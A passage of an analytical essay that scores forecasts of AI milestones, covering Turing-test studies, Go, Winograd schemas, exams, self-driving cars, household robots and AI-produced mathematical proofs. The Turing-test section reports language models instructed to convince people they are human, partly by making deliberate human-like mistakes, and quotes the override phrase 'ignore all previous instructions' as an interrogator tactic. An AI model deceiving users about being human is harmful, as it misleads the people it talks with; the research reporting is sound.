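A prompt is the set of written instructions a language model receives before a conversation. The basic prompt stated that the model was about to take part in a Turing test and that its goal was to convince the interrogator it was human. It also included background such as the instructions given to participants and some recent news. The persona prompt added a character for the model to play, a young, rather introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang.

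Adding the character raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73% and LLaMa's from 38% to 56%. Bergen explains in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models could appear human but were less able to work out on their own how to do it. They won partly by making human-like mistakes. Turing had suggested that a machine would deliberately make arithmetic errors so that its accuracy didn't expose it.

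The AGI-09 respondent who argued that a machine would have to fake human idiosyncrasies had identified a real obstacle, though written instructions could largely remove it. The models had learned these idiosyncrasies from human writing but didn't reliably display them until someone described a character to play.

The interrogators' questions help explain why a character mattered so much. In 61% of games they made small talk, for example about the witness's day or job, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they gave reasons for their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's style of language.

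Questions about human experiences were among the least effective at exposing the machine, although Kapor had expected them to work well. Jones and Bergen suggest that models can answer such questions easily because their training text includes so much about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. That text can't include everything people know about these experiences, but it apparently includes enough for a model to fool a stranger for 15 minutes.

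### Objections and replies

Critics of the original experiments could reasonably say that five minutes is too short. The data gave some support to this, since interrogators facing LLaMa were more accurate in longer games. Jones and Bergen responded with the 15-minute experiment, in which nobody could stop early and the typical conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers tested GPT-5 instead. Both models passed the longer test.

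LLaMa's win rate among Prolific participants was nine points lower at 15 minutes than at five, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The drop from GPT-4.5's 76% to GPT-5's 59% is harder to interpret because both the model and the test length changed. Jones and Bergen left tests of an hour or more to future work.

Another objection is that the interrogators were untrained. Jones and Bergen found that people who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were no better at spotting them. This is useful evidence about the general public, but it doesn't show how well specialists would do. The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or tried to override the model's instructions with commands such as "ignore all previous instructions", tactics an expert would presumably try early. Jones and Bergen agree that later studies should recruit experts, pay people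 for correct answers and let them practise with feedback.

Jones and Bergen are less willing to concede that the persona prompt undermines the result. They point out that every AI system needs instructions of some kind, and that ELIZA's behaviour also came from rules a person wrote. Without a prompt, a language model would fail for the trivial reason that it would admit to being an AI. Developers could also train the same behaviour into a model so that it needed no prompt. It still matters that Jones and Bergen had to search for the right persona, trying five prompts and seven models in an earlier exploratory study. They then tested the best combinations on new games, so the high win rates aren't just the luckiest results from the search.

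The persona also resembles the trick that discredited Goostman, since both programs pretended to be young people whose manner might excuse odd answers. The three-party design is a partial defence, because Goostman's character lowered the judges' expectations, whereas GPT-4.5 had to seem more human than an actual person in the next chat window. Jones and Bergen's further claim that a machine can't succeed by superficial tricks alone seems too strong. If interrogators decide largely by style, a machine with a convincing style can beat a real person who writes stiffly.

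Jones and Bergen argue that a machine can be indistinguishable from a human even if it is chosen 73% of the time, because people also differ in how often they would be chosen. If two people played as witnesses, one might win most of the time because of their personality or way of writing. Interrogators pick whoever best fits their idea of a human, and only the machine had been instructed to play an introverted 19-year-old.

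### Scoring the 2040 forecast twice

A machine passed the five-minute version of the Turing test in 2025. The AGI-09 group's median forecast was 2040, which was 15 years too late (a signed error of −15 years). Turing's own forecast of about 2000 was some 25 years too early. Linear interpolation between the group's 10% date of 2020 and its 50% date of 2040 gives about a 20% chance of a pass by 2025, so the group's forecasts implied that a pass that early was unlikely but quite possible.

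The surveyors, however, had told respondents who asked to think of a one-hour conversation. Nobody appears to have published a controlled three-party test of that length by December 2026, so the forecast is still open under this definition and has no signed error. The same straight line gives a 22% chance of a pass by 2026, which allows a Brier score for each version:

| | Five-minute test | One-hour test |
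|---|---|---|
| First demonstrated pass | 2025 | none yet |
| Signed error | −15 years | unknown |
| Chance given for a pass by 2026 | 22% | 22% |
| Brier score | 0.61 | 0.05 |

The same forecast therefore looks bad or very good depending on the length of the conversation. The 0.05 makes the group look slightly better than it should, because the lack of a pass may only mean that nobody has run the test. If someone ran it next year and a machine passed, the group's forecast would have been 13 years too late on this version as well.

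The chance of a pass depends on what the respondents imagined happening during the hour. AI Impacts infers from the paper's wording that the surveyors meant ordinary social conversation. Given the 15-minute results, it would be surprising if current models did much worse than people in an hour of such conversation. But at least one respondent had assumed expert judges, and we can infer little from the existing experiments about how models would do with them. The median of 2040 therefore probably mixes forecasts of several different events.

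### Forecasts for a longer test

Since 2022, Metaculus forecasters have been predicting when an AI will pass a stricter version of the test, in which well-informed judges deliberately try to expose the machine. In October 2025, the 175 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) had a combined median date of 10 May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033. The date Metaculus showed a month earlier was almost the same, 11 April 2029.

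Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked whether an AI would pass the test under the rules of the Kurzweil–Kapor bet before 2030. By October 2025, the combined forecast of 525 people was 85%. The AGI-09 group's dates imply only about a 28% chance that an AI would pass any version of the test by 2029.

Users of Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, were much less sure. In November 2025, two of its markets about the bet, listed beside *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*, stood at 52% and 55%. The two groups' estimates for nearly the same event, made at nearly the same time, differed by at least 30 percentage points.

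Part of the gap may come from doubts about whether anyone will hold the test. In a separate Manifold market, *AGI When?*, traders forecast the year in which an AI capable of passing a high-quality adversarial test will exist. The expected year moved from 2036 in March 2026 to 2046 by May. AI progress surely didn't slow enough in two months to explain that change. Some traders argued that nobody would train an AI to pass and that no one was planning a test, which are reasons to expect the market to resolve late even if the ability comes early.

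This problem affects the bet less because its rules provide for a final session in 2029. Kurzweil could call an earlier session, but he or someone else would have to raise the money for it. A machine might therefore be able to pass years before anyone records a pass, so a forecaster could be right about the technology but wrong about the date.

### Moving the goalposts

People who study AI often complain that when a machine does something that was supposed to require intelligence, critics decide that it doesn't count. Reactions to the Turing test can look like an example. In Communications of the ACM, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts that language models arguably pass but calls them "deeply flawed imitators". Sarah Dillon, a professor at Cambridge, says in the same article that the models show the test is irrelevant.

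Anyone who accepted a five-minute test before 2025 and now insists on two hours has raised the standard after the fact. Kapor and Kurzweil haven't, because they specified two hours in 2002, and neither have the AGI-09 surveyors, who specified one hour in 2009. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad sets a far stricter standard in *The Turing Test at 75 (with ChatGPT)* (2025), where he argues that the machine's abilities would have to be indistinguishable from a person's over a whole lifetime. People can reasonably hold this view, but they can't use it to score a forecast about a one-hour chat.

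One can also accept that a machine has passed and conclude that the test was weaker evidence than people thought. Forecasters usually choose a milestone because they believe only a system with much broader abilities could reach it. Kurzweil stated this belief openly when he said that no set of tricks could pass the test. If a system reaches the milestone without those abilities, the forecast of the date can still be scored, but reaching the milestone is no longer good evidence that a system has them.

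The persona prompt is good evidence that this has happened with short Turing tests. GPT-4.5's win rate doubled with the prompt, although the model could reason equally well without it, so interrogators weren't responding mainly to intelligence. Bergen says that the test increasingly measures how humanlike a machine seems. Interrogators were most accurate when they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something an AI would know.

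The difficulty of the test also changes as people get used to machines. An interrogator in 1950 might have tried chess or arithmetic, which would now be a poor way to identify the human. Jones and Bergen expect results to keep changing as people's ideas of what an AI sounds like change, so the same system might pass in 2025 and fail in 2035.

Turing's forecast about educated opinion has proved less accurate than his forecast about the game. People talk casually about a chatbot "thinking", but anyone who seriously argues that chatbots think can still expect to be contradicted. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, divides opinion into three camps: those who think language models have passed the Turing test and show signs of intelligence, those who think they have passed without being intelligent, and those who deny that they have passed.

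Several researchers have suggested replacements for the Turing test. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng (2026) proposes a new "Turing-AGI Test", arguing that the traditional one can't reliably detect general intelligence. In "The next Turing tests" (*Science*, August 2026), José Hernández-Orallo, Katherine Collins and colleagues argue that researchers largely gave up the test as a formal benchmark years ago, but that its focus on humanlike intelligence still shapes debates about artificial general intelligence, according to a summary in CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026).

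They suggest judging AI from three standpoints instead. Diversity concerns whether a system's strengths and weaknesses suit its role, without ranking every system on a single scale leading to human level. Partnership concerns whether people who work with AI become more capable or lose skills by relying on it. Systemicity concerns the wider and longer-term effects on society.

These are probably better questions for someone deciding how to use an AI system, but they are much harder to turn into milestones, because a system can suit one role and not another, and its effects on people's skills may take years to appear. To predict a date, a forecaster would first have to pick a particular role or effect and set a threshold for it.

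## Go, school exams, driving and housework: which tasks came early and which late

Anyone who gives dates for several tasks also ranks them by difficulty, at least roughly, and the ranking can be wrong even when the average date is about right. The 2016 ESPAI is a good place to see this because it covered games, writing and physical work. The waits in this table are the medians reported by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*

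| Task | Expected wait from 2016 | First done |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 3 years | not by 2023 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 3.6 years | 2019 |
| Fold laundry like a clothing store employee | 5.6 years | close in 2026 |
| Write simple Python code | 8.2 years | 2021 |
| Assemble any Lego set | 8.4 years | apparently not yet |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 9.6 years | 2023 |
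| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km | 11.8 years | 2026 |

The dates up to 2023 come from Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*. Researchers predicted the date for poker almost exactly, but they wrongly expected a robot to fold shirts four years before a program could write a decent history essay.

Respondents to the 2022 survey ranked the tasks less accurately than the 2016 group, who did have some sense of the order, as Levermore's shuffling test showed. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the 2022 respondents expected AI to master the tasks and the order in which it did, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. AI had not yet mastered most of the tasks at the time, so that figure could change a good deal.

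### Go

According to *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016), programs had mastered noughts and crosses by 1952, checkers by 1994 and chess by 1997, but all attempts to master the board game Go had failed. Players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, so a program can't search far ahead. Positions are also hard to judge. A chess program can judge a position fairly well by adding up the values of the pieces, but all Go stones are worth the same, and strong players often can't explain why one arrangement is better than another.

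In 2006 the French programmer Rémi Coulom found a partial solution, Monte Carlo tree search. A program using this method plays many partly random games from the current position, tracks which first moves tend to win, and spends more of its remaining time on those. *Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) suggested that this use of randomness might finally let programs master the game. In March 2014 Coulom's program, Crazy Stone, beat the professional Norimoto Yoda, but only with a head start of four stones. Two months later Coulom told *Wired*, somewhat reluctantly, that winning without a head start might take another ten years.

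It took two years, so Coulom's signed error was about −8 years. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one in March 2016. AlphaGo still used tree search, but it added a neural network that suggested promising moves and another that estimated who was winning. Both networks learned from some 30 million positions in human games and then from AlphaGo's games against itself. Ten years was a sensible guess for tree search improving at its usual pace, but the ability to judge positions that earlier programs lacked came from a kind of network that researchers outside computer Go had developed to recognise images.

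The 2016 ESPAI opened less than two months after the Lee Sedol match, and it included a Go milestone that AlphaGo hadn't met. A program had to beat the best players after training on only as many games as they had played, which tests how efficiently it learns as well as how well it plays. Grace and colleagues estimated that AlphaGo had played a hundred million games against itself and that Lee had played perhaps 50,000 in his life. Respondents expected the milestone to be met in 17.6 years.

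### Winograd schemas

In 2011 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed replacing the Turing test with one that a program couldn't pass by evasion or charm. It consisted of short puzzles called Winograd schemas, after the AI researcher Terry Winograd, who had written an early example. In one of Levesque's puzzles, the program reads "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big" and has to say what "it" refers to. The answer is the trophy, but it becomes the suitcase if "big" is replaced with "small."

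A person gets the answer by knowing that a thing has to be smaller than its container. Grammar doesn't help, because the two sentences have the same structure. Counting which words tend to occur together shouldn't help much either, since trophies and suitcases can both be big or small. Other schemas depend on knowing why people get angry or ask for favours, and Levesque expected that a program would need broad knowledge of this kind to do well.

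At a competition in 2016 the best program got 58% right, not much better than guessing. Two years later Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le, at Google, got 64% with a very simple method. They replaced the pronoun with each candidate and chose whichever sentence a language model rated as more probable. OpenAI's GPT-2 reached 71% in early 2019, and later that year Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI reached 90% with a model trained on tens of thousands of similar puzzles.

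Nobody seems to have collected dated forecasts for this milestone, so it has no signed error, but probably few people who saw the 2016 results expected 90% within three years. It is less clear whether the models had the knowledge Levesque wanted. Sakaguchi's group also built a harder collection by filtering out puzzles that could be solved by word associations, and their best model got 79% on it, against 94% for people. Some of the original success therefore came from shortcuts. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 87.5% on the harder collection in 2023, so shortcuts of that kind can't be the main explanation for later models' performance.

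### School exams

The AGI-09 group's median date for matching a third-grade pupil was 2030. The closest early test was in science. In a public contest that ended in 2016, the best program got 59% on multiple-choice questions for eighth-graders, who are about 13. In 2019 the Allen Institute's program Aristo got over 90% on the questions without diagrams in New York State's eighth-grade science exam.

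Aristo worked five grades above the milestone's level, but in only one subject and only on multiple-choice questions. One AGI-09 respondent had predicted that a program might pass the exam without being as intelligent as a child, which closely describes Aristo. By 2023 the limit to one subject no longer mattered much, because GPT-4 could write essays, do arithmetic problems and get the top score on Advanced Placement Biology, an exam that American students take for college credit. If the milestone means passing a third-grade test, 2023 is a safe date and the signed error is −7 years. If Aristo counts, the error is −11 years.

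Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, written that year, points out that almost anyone five years earlier would have expected the biology exam to require substantial reasoning, but GPT-4 apparently managed with shallow reasoning and vast knowledge. It adds that the tasks AI was then mastering needed no background about a particular workplace or person, and that a qualified human could do each in a few minutes without going back to revise. Exam questions are like this by design, since examiners have to be fair to students they have never met. Models have since taken on much longer tasks, but these features help explain why exams came early.

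The other description of the milestone, solving problems as well as a pupil does, is harder to date. If it covers only written problems, models met it at about the same time. If it also covers physical problems that a nine-year-old can solve, such as getting a knot out of a shoelace, the robots described below are better evidence than any exam.

### Driverless cars

The early forecasts for driverless cars came mostly from people who were building them. In September 2012 Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said ordinary people would be able to use the cars within five years. Ford announced in August 2016 that it would have cars without steering wheels in large-scale commercial service by 2021. Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020.

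Brin was the closest. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public in October 2020, though only in part of the Phoenix area. Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022 without launching its service. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, in a small number of cars with a human supervisor on board. By early 2026 Waymo was giving about 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, and Baidu ran a driverless service in several Chinese cities. Driverless cars have arguably arrived in San Francisco, but not where most people live.

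Researchers were more cautious than carmakers. In 2016 they expected truck driving to become automatable by 2027, according to Grace and colleagues. Driverless trucks began hauling freight in Texas in 2025, but the milestone requires machines that can do the whole occupation better and more cheaply than people, which is unlikely to happen in the next year.

Self-driving cars took longer than forecast despite rapid progress. Second Thoughts attributes the delay to problems that emerge only gradually. Engineers can't find out how a car copes with rubbish blowing across the road until it can stay in its lane, and it won't drive far enough to encounter many fire engines until it can cope with rubbish. One car drove into wet concrete, and hardly anyone foresaw that people in San Francisco would disable cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets.

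Early tests of self-driving cars were misleading because they were too short to include most rare situations. Suppose a situation occurs once in every 100,000 miles. A car on a 10,000-mile trial has about a 90% chance of never meeting it, while a fleet that drives ten million miles will meet it about 100 times. If there are a thousand such situations, the trial car will miss about 900 of them, and its engineers won't know what they are.

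The tasks also require different levels of reliability. A student can pass an exam with one answer in ten wrong, but a car that mishandled one junction in ten thousand would be too dangerous to ride in. Forecasters who based their dates for a finished product on a good demonstration probably underestimated the work needed to get from mostly right to almost never wrong.

### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists the forecast as missed. American hospitals offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and demand for radiologists was high.

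This verdict is fair to Hinton's advice about training but a bit harsh on his technical forecast. In January 2020, within his five years, Google researchers published a system that detected breast cancer in mammograms more accurately than six radiologists did. The system read one type of image and looked for one disease, while a radiologist reads many types and has to notice things nobody asked about. Radiologists also talk to patients, advise other doctors and carry out procedures. In 2025 Hinton said that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis.

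Forecasters often predict when a machine will do the part of a job that looks most like skilled work, then wrongly assume the rest will follow. In radiology, reading scans faster may even increase the demand for them.

### Laundry, running and Lego

The ESPAI has three milestones that need a robot. The medians here are as Alexander lists them.

| Task | 2016 median | 2022 median | December 2026 | Error for 2016 | Error for 2022 |
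|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | 2021.5 | 2027 | close | about +5 or more | about −1 or later |
| 5 km race | 2026 | 2032 | met, arguably | 0 | −6 |
| Any Lego set | 2026 | 2027 | apparently open | unknown | unknown |

Robots have quickly become better at folding laundry since the second survey. In 2022, researchers in Berkeley and Karlsruhe built a two-armed robot that folded 30 to 40 garments an hour, compared with an average of three to six for earlier robots (NPR, 2022). It succeeded 93% of the time. In July 2026, Sunday Robotics' home robot folded laundry with 99% success in homes it had never seen, according to humanoid.guide's *Sunday declares laundry “solved”* (2026). By September, a robot from the company XYZ took about 25 seconds per garment, half its earlier time, with 96% success (Financial News' *Optimizing a Chinese Robot with AI Cuts Clothing-Folding Time by 25 Seconds*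 (2026)).

A dry-cleaning company quoted by NPR allows 20 minutes for an average load. At 25 seconds each, a robot would fold 48 garments in that time, which is roughly the pace of a person at home. The milestone's standard is shop staff, who fold all day and are presumably quicker. But the survey asked only about feasibility, and on that looser criterion a scorer could defend 2026 as the date. No robot can yet reliably do the whole laundry, which includes carrying the basket, sorting the clothes, loading the machine, hanging everything up and ironing it, as interest.co.nz notes.

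Running came early. In April 2026 a humanoid robot made by the phone company Honor finished a half marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes 26 seconds, beating the human record of 57 minutes 20 seconds (Ars Technica's *Robot runner handily beats humans in half-marathon, setting new record* (2026)). The robot averaged just under 12 minutes per 5 km, while the human track record for that distance is 12 minutes 35 seconds. The winner of the previous year's robot race had taken two hours and 40 minutes. In August another model ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record, though several of the robot sprinters hit a padded barrier after their runs (Associated Press' *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026)).

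Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026) gives reasons not to overstate this result. The robots ran on a separate course that had been mapped and rehearsed, support crews followed them, and remote pilots steered 62% of the entries. Honor's winner navigated by itself, but it crashed into a barricade and its handlers had to stand it up again. The roboticist Rodney Brooks called the race "a stupid publicity stunt" and said the robots were nowhere near safe enough to run in a crowd. He is right about what the robots can't do, but the survey's milestone was beating the fastest runners through city streets, and it doesn't mention a crowd. A strict scorer might require a race against people, but such a race is almost certainly feasible.

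The Lego milestone requires building any set from its instructions with non-specialised hardware, so building one impressive model doesn't meet it. Whether the milestone is overdue depends on how the survey is summarised. Grace and colleagues' averaged curves from 2016 give a median of 2024, two years earlier than Alexander's figure. They put the median for the race in late 2027 or early 2028, so by that measure the race came a year or two early.

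The median dates for the running race, laundry and Lego all moved later between 2016 and 2022. In 2023, respondents who were asked for years moved their date for the race about three and a half years earlier, while their dates for laundry and Lego hardly changed, according to test results in an appendix by Grace and colleagues. The change for running was in the right direction and came three years before the Beijing race.

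### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the best-known account of why people misjudge which of these tasks are harder for computers. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), he observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. He argued that animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and that evolution has made the brain so good at both that we don't notice the effort. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so we are still bad at it and find it hard.

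Go and laundry fit this pattern well. Driving partly fits it too, since a teenager can learn in a few dozen hours only because humans have already evolved good eyesight and a sense of what other people are about to do. Yanran Ding, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, made a similar point to Scientific American about the Beijing race, saying that people wrongly assume outrunning a human is harder for a robot than folding laundry.

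Running doesn't fit Moravec's explanation neatly. It is a very old skill, and he named mobility as one of the things that would be hard for machines, so on evolutionary grounds one would expect running to come late. But his comparison was with a one-year-old, who can't fold a shirt or run a half marathon, so neither task is quite the kind he had in mind. Getting a two-legged robot to run outdoors at all took decades. Then engineers learned to train robots by trial and error in simulation, where falls do no damage, and after that they mainly needed better motors and cooling.

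Fluent conversation is a bigger problem for Moravec's paradox. Small children talk without effort, and for sixty years machines couldn't, which seemed to strongly support the paradox. Now chatbots converse well, while robots still struggle with fitted sheets. Language evolved recently, so one could group it with abstract thought, but conversation also draws on the much older ability to read other people's intentions. Someone who applied the paradox in 2010 by asking what people find easy would have expected conversation to be among the last abilities to arrive. The Winograd schemas are a smaller example of the same failure.

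The supply of training examples seems to explain the order better. People have written down an enormous number of conversations, exam answers and stories about why someone was angry. Go programs can generate their own games, and running robots can practise in simulation. Nobody had a comparable record of how hands handle a crumpled shirt by touch, and cloth is difficult to simulate. *Figure's Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* offers some direct evidence. Figure took the neural network that its humanoid already used for handling packages and taught it to fold towels by adding new data, without changing its design or training settings.

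This explanation was made in hindsight, and it doesn't fit every task. Car companies have recorded a huge amount of driving, yet self-driving cars still came late, probably because even that record contains few examples of unusual events and because mistakes can kill. Neither explanation fits Angry Birds. A program can practise the game any number of times, and researchers in both 2016 and 2022 expected AI to master it before any other task. AI still hadn't done so when Alexander wrote in 2023, perhaps because few well-funded teams cared about the game.

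The two explanations lead to different forecasts for physical work. According to VentureBeat, researchers in 2023 put wiring a new house about 17 years away, a cautious date that fits Moravec's explanation. But if the main obstacle is a shortage of recorded examples, robot companies can pay people to produce them, and that estimate could turn out to be as wrong as Coulom's was for Go.

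## Mathematics and scientific discovery

Forecasters missed by more years in mathematics than on any of the tasks above. In the 2016 ESPAI, the median forecast for when AI could prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals was 2066, the latest date on Alexander's list of the survey's milestones. AI was proving such theorems by 2026.

The 2023 ESPAI added a harder milestone, solving a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven such problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each, and mathematicians had solved only one before 2026. The median forecasts in 2023 were 22 years for publishable theorems and 27 years for a Millennium-type problem, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. The December 2024 survey's date comes from Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost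 everyone underestimated it* (2026).

Other forecasters gave probabilities. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked experts and superforecasters about AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters are people with a proven record on short-range, mostly geopolitical questions. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey begun in 2025, asked about AI solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium problem. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) puts the median expert's chance of this at 60% by 2040, and Bazir, in *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*, gives 20% by 2030.

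| Milestone | Forecasters | Forecast | First done | Came early by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% by 2025 | July 2025 | – |
| Olympiad gold | XPT experts, 2022 | 8.6% by 2025 | July 2025 | – |
| Match the top Putnam competitors | ESPAI, 2016 | 2051 | 2026 at the latest | 25 years or more |
| Match the top Putnam competitors | ESPAI, 2022 | 2027 | 2026 at the latest | 1 year or more |
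| Prove theorems fit for top journals | ESPAI, 2016 | 2066 | 2026, arguably | 40 years |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | ESPAI, 2022 | 2037 | 2026, arguably | 11 years |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | ESPAI, 2023 | 2045 | 2026, arguably | 19 years |
| Solve a Millennium-type problem | ESPAI, 2023 | 2050 | 2026 | 24 years |
| Solve a Millennium-type problem | ESPAI, 2024 | about 2054 | 2026 | 28 years |
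| Solve a Millennium problem or substantially assist | LEAP experts, 2025 | 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | September 2026 | – |

The Putnam is a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. ESPAI asked respondents when it would become feasible for AI to match the contest's best students. A system that can settle questions no mathematician had answered can almost certainly match those students on questions with known answers. The task may well have become feasible before 2026.

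The date for the theorem-proving milestone depends on how strictly one reads it. AI Impacts' full wording requires a machine that routinely proves publishable theorems by itself and also thinks of the theorems. In October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open problems at once. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta report that most came from a single prompt. That is routine and close to working alone, but people had posed the problems, so a strict scorer could leave the milestone open.

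Between 2016 and 2022, the median date for theorems moved 29 years earlier and the Putnam date 24 years earlier, while most of the survey's other dates moved later. In 2023 the theorem date moved later, from 2037 to 2045, and in the next survey the date for a Millennium-type problem moved from 2050 to about 2054. Different ways of summarising the answers may explain part of these later dates. In a survey of more than a thousand published researchers, taken 21 months before AI solved a Millennium problem, the median expected wait for such a result was about 30 years.

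### Scoring the Olympiad forecasts

AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. People had written the problems and knew the solutions, but the systems had to find their own proofs.

This is the fairest forecast in the table to score, because its deadline has passed. The Brier scores, where lower is better, are:

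| Group | Chance given | Score, since AI reached gold | Score if it had not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 | 0.0005 |
| Experts | 8.6% | (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84 | 0.007 |

Both groups scored far worse than the 0.25 they would have received for answering 50%. By giving a lower probability than the experts, the superforecasters could improve their score by only 0.007 if the event didn't happen, but would worsen it by 0.12 if it did. The lower forecast had a better expected score only if the true chance was below about 5.5%, halfway between the two forecasts.

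One event can't show that either group was badly calibrated, because an event with an 8.6% chance happens about one time in 12, and one with a 2.3% chance about one time in 43. The other wrong forecasts in mathematics make bad luck a less convincing explanation, but they aren't independent evidence, because much the same generation of AI systems produced all the results.

LEAP's forecasts are harder to score fairly now because of censoring, meaning that a forecast can be scored before its deadline only if the event happens. If the events of September 2026 count, the experts' 20% chance by 2030 gets a Brier score of 0.64, but if AI had solved nothing, the forecast would still be open.

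### What people contributed to the open problems

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. People supplied the question, and the model found the argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes it as the first somewhat famous problem that a language model had resolved. The Decoder (May 2026) reported in "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning..." that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

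People did more of the groundwork for the next big result. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the Millennium problem asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite at some point. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that it can.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes 10,000 AI agents working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that the mathematicians coordinated the work but didn't contribute subject expertise, and puts the cost at $10 million or more. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents had a proof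 88 hours after the first of them started. Another model then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

Howlett (2026) reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that the proof follows an approach the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed earlier. Tao (2026), a mathematician at UCLA, explains that their method builds a solution in rounds. Each round adds small, rapid ripples to the existing, slower flow, which amplifies them until they take over and the next round can begin.

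Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had already spent almost a year on related problems, with a lot of help from AI. Just before OpenAI's announcement, they released a proof that the Euler equations, a version for fluids without friction, can blow up when an outside force acts on the fluid. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had adopted their method after hearing of their progress. OpenAI denies seeing their work, though it can't rule out that data from their use of its products helped improve its models. It says it began after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. Even without details, such a rumour would help a company decide where to spend $10 million.

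Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) describes the Navier–Stokes problem as "apparently" settled, but the Millennium prize for it is still unclaimed. The institute considers an award only after a solution has appeared in a peer-reviewed journal and gone through a two-year review, and OpenAI doesn't plan to seek the prize. According to Europa Press' *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes depende* (2026), the institute will also assess whether the solution depends crucially on earlier findings, so some of the credit could conceivably go to the people behind those findings.

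The theorem is better supported, because it passed the check in Lean. In October, however, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that OpenAI's written proof and its Lean proof don't correspond, according to Torres's summary. The check therefore confirms the theorem but not the written proof that mathematicians have been reading. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result, a flow that breaks down with no outside force, in a paper that was readable but incomplete.

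Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how much the number of primes below a given number can differ from a standard estimate. Alpöge had worked with Anthropic's model Claude for about six weeks and proposed the initial strategy. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. An expert played a much larger part in this proof than in OpenAI's.

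The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper. The Lean community certified it the next day. Rubinstein separately ran all 175,187 files through Lean, tested everything the main theorems depend on with a second, independently written checker, and found no errors (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

How much people contributed to a proof matters a good deal when scoring these forecasts. In Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 for an AI "operating independently" to solve one of the problems and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. Their forecast is still open by those criteria, while LEAP's looser wording would also cover a proof in which AI only gave substantial help.

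### Why the misses were so large

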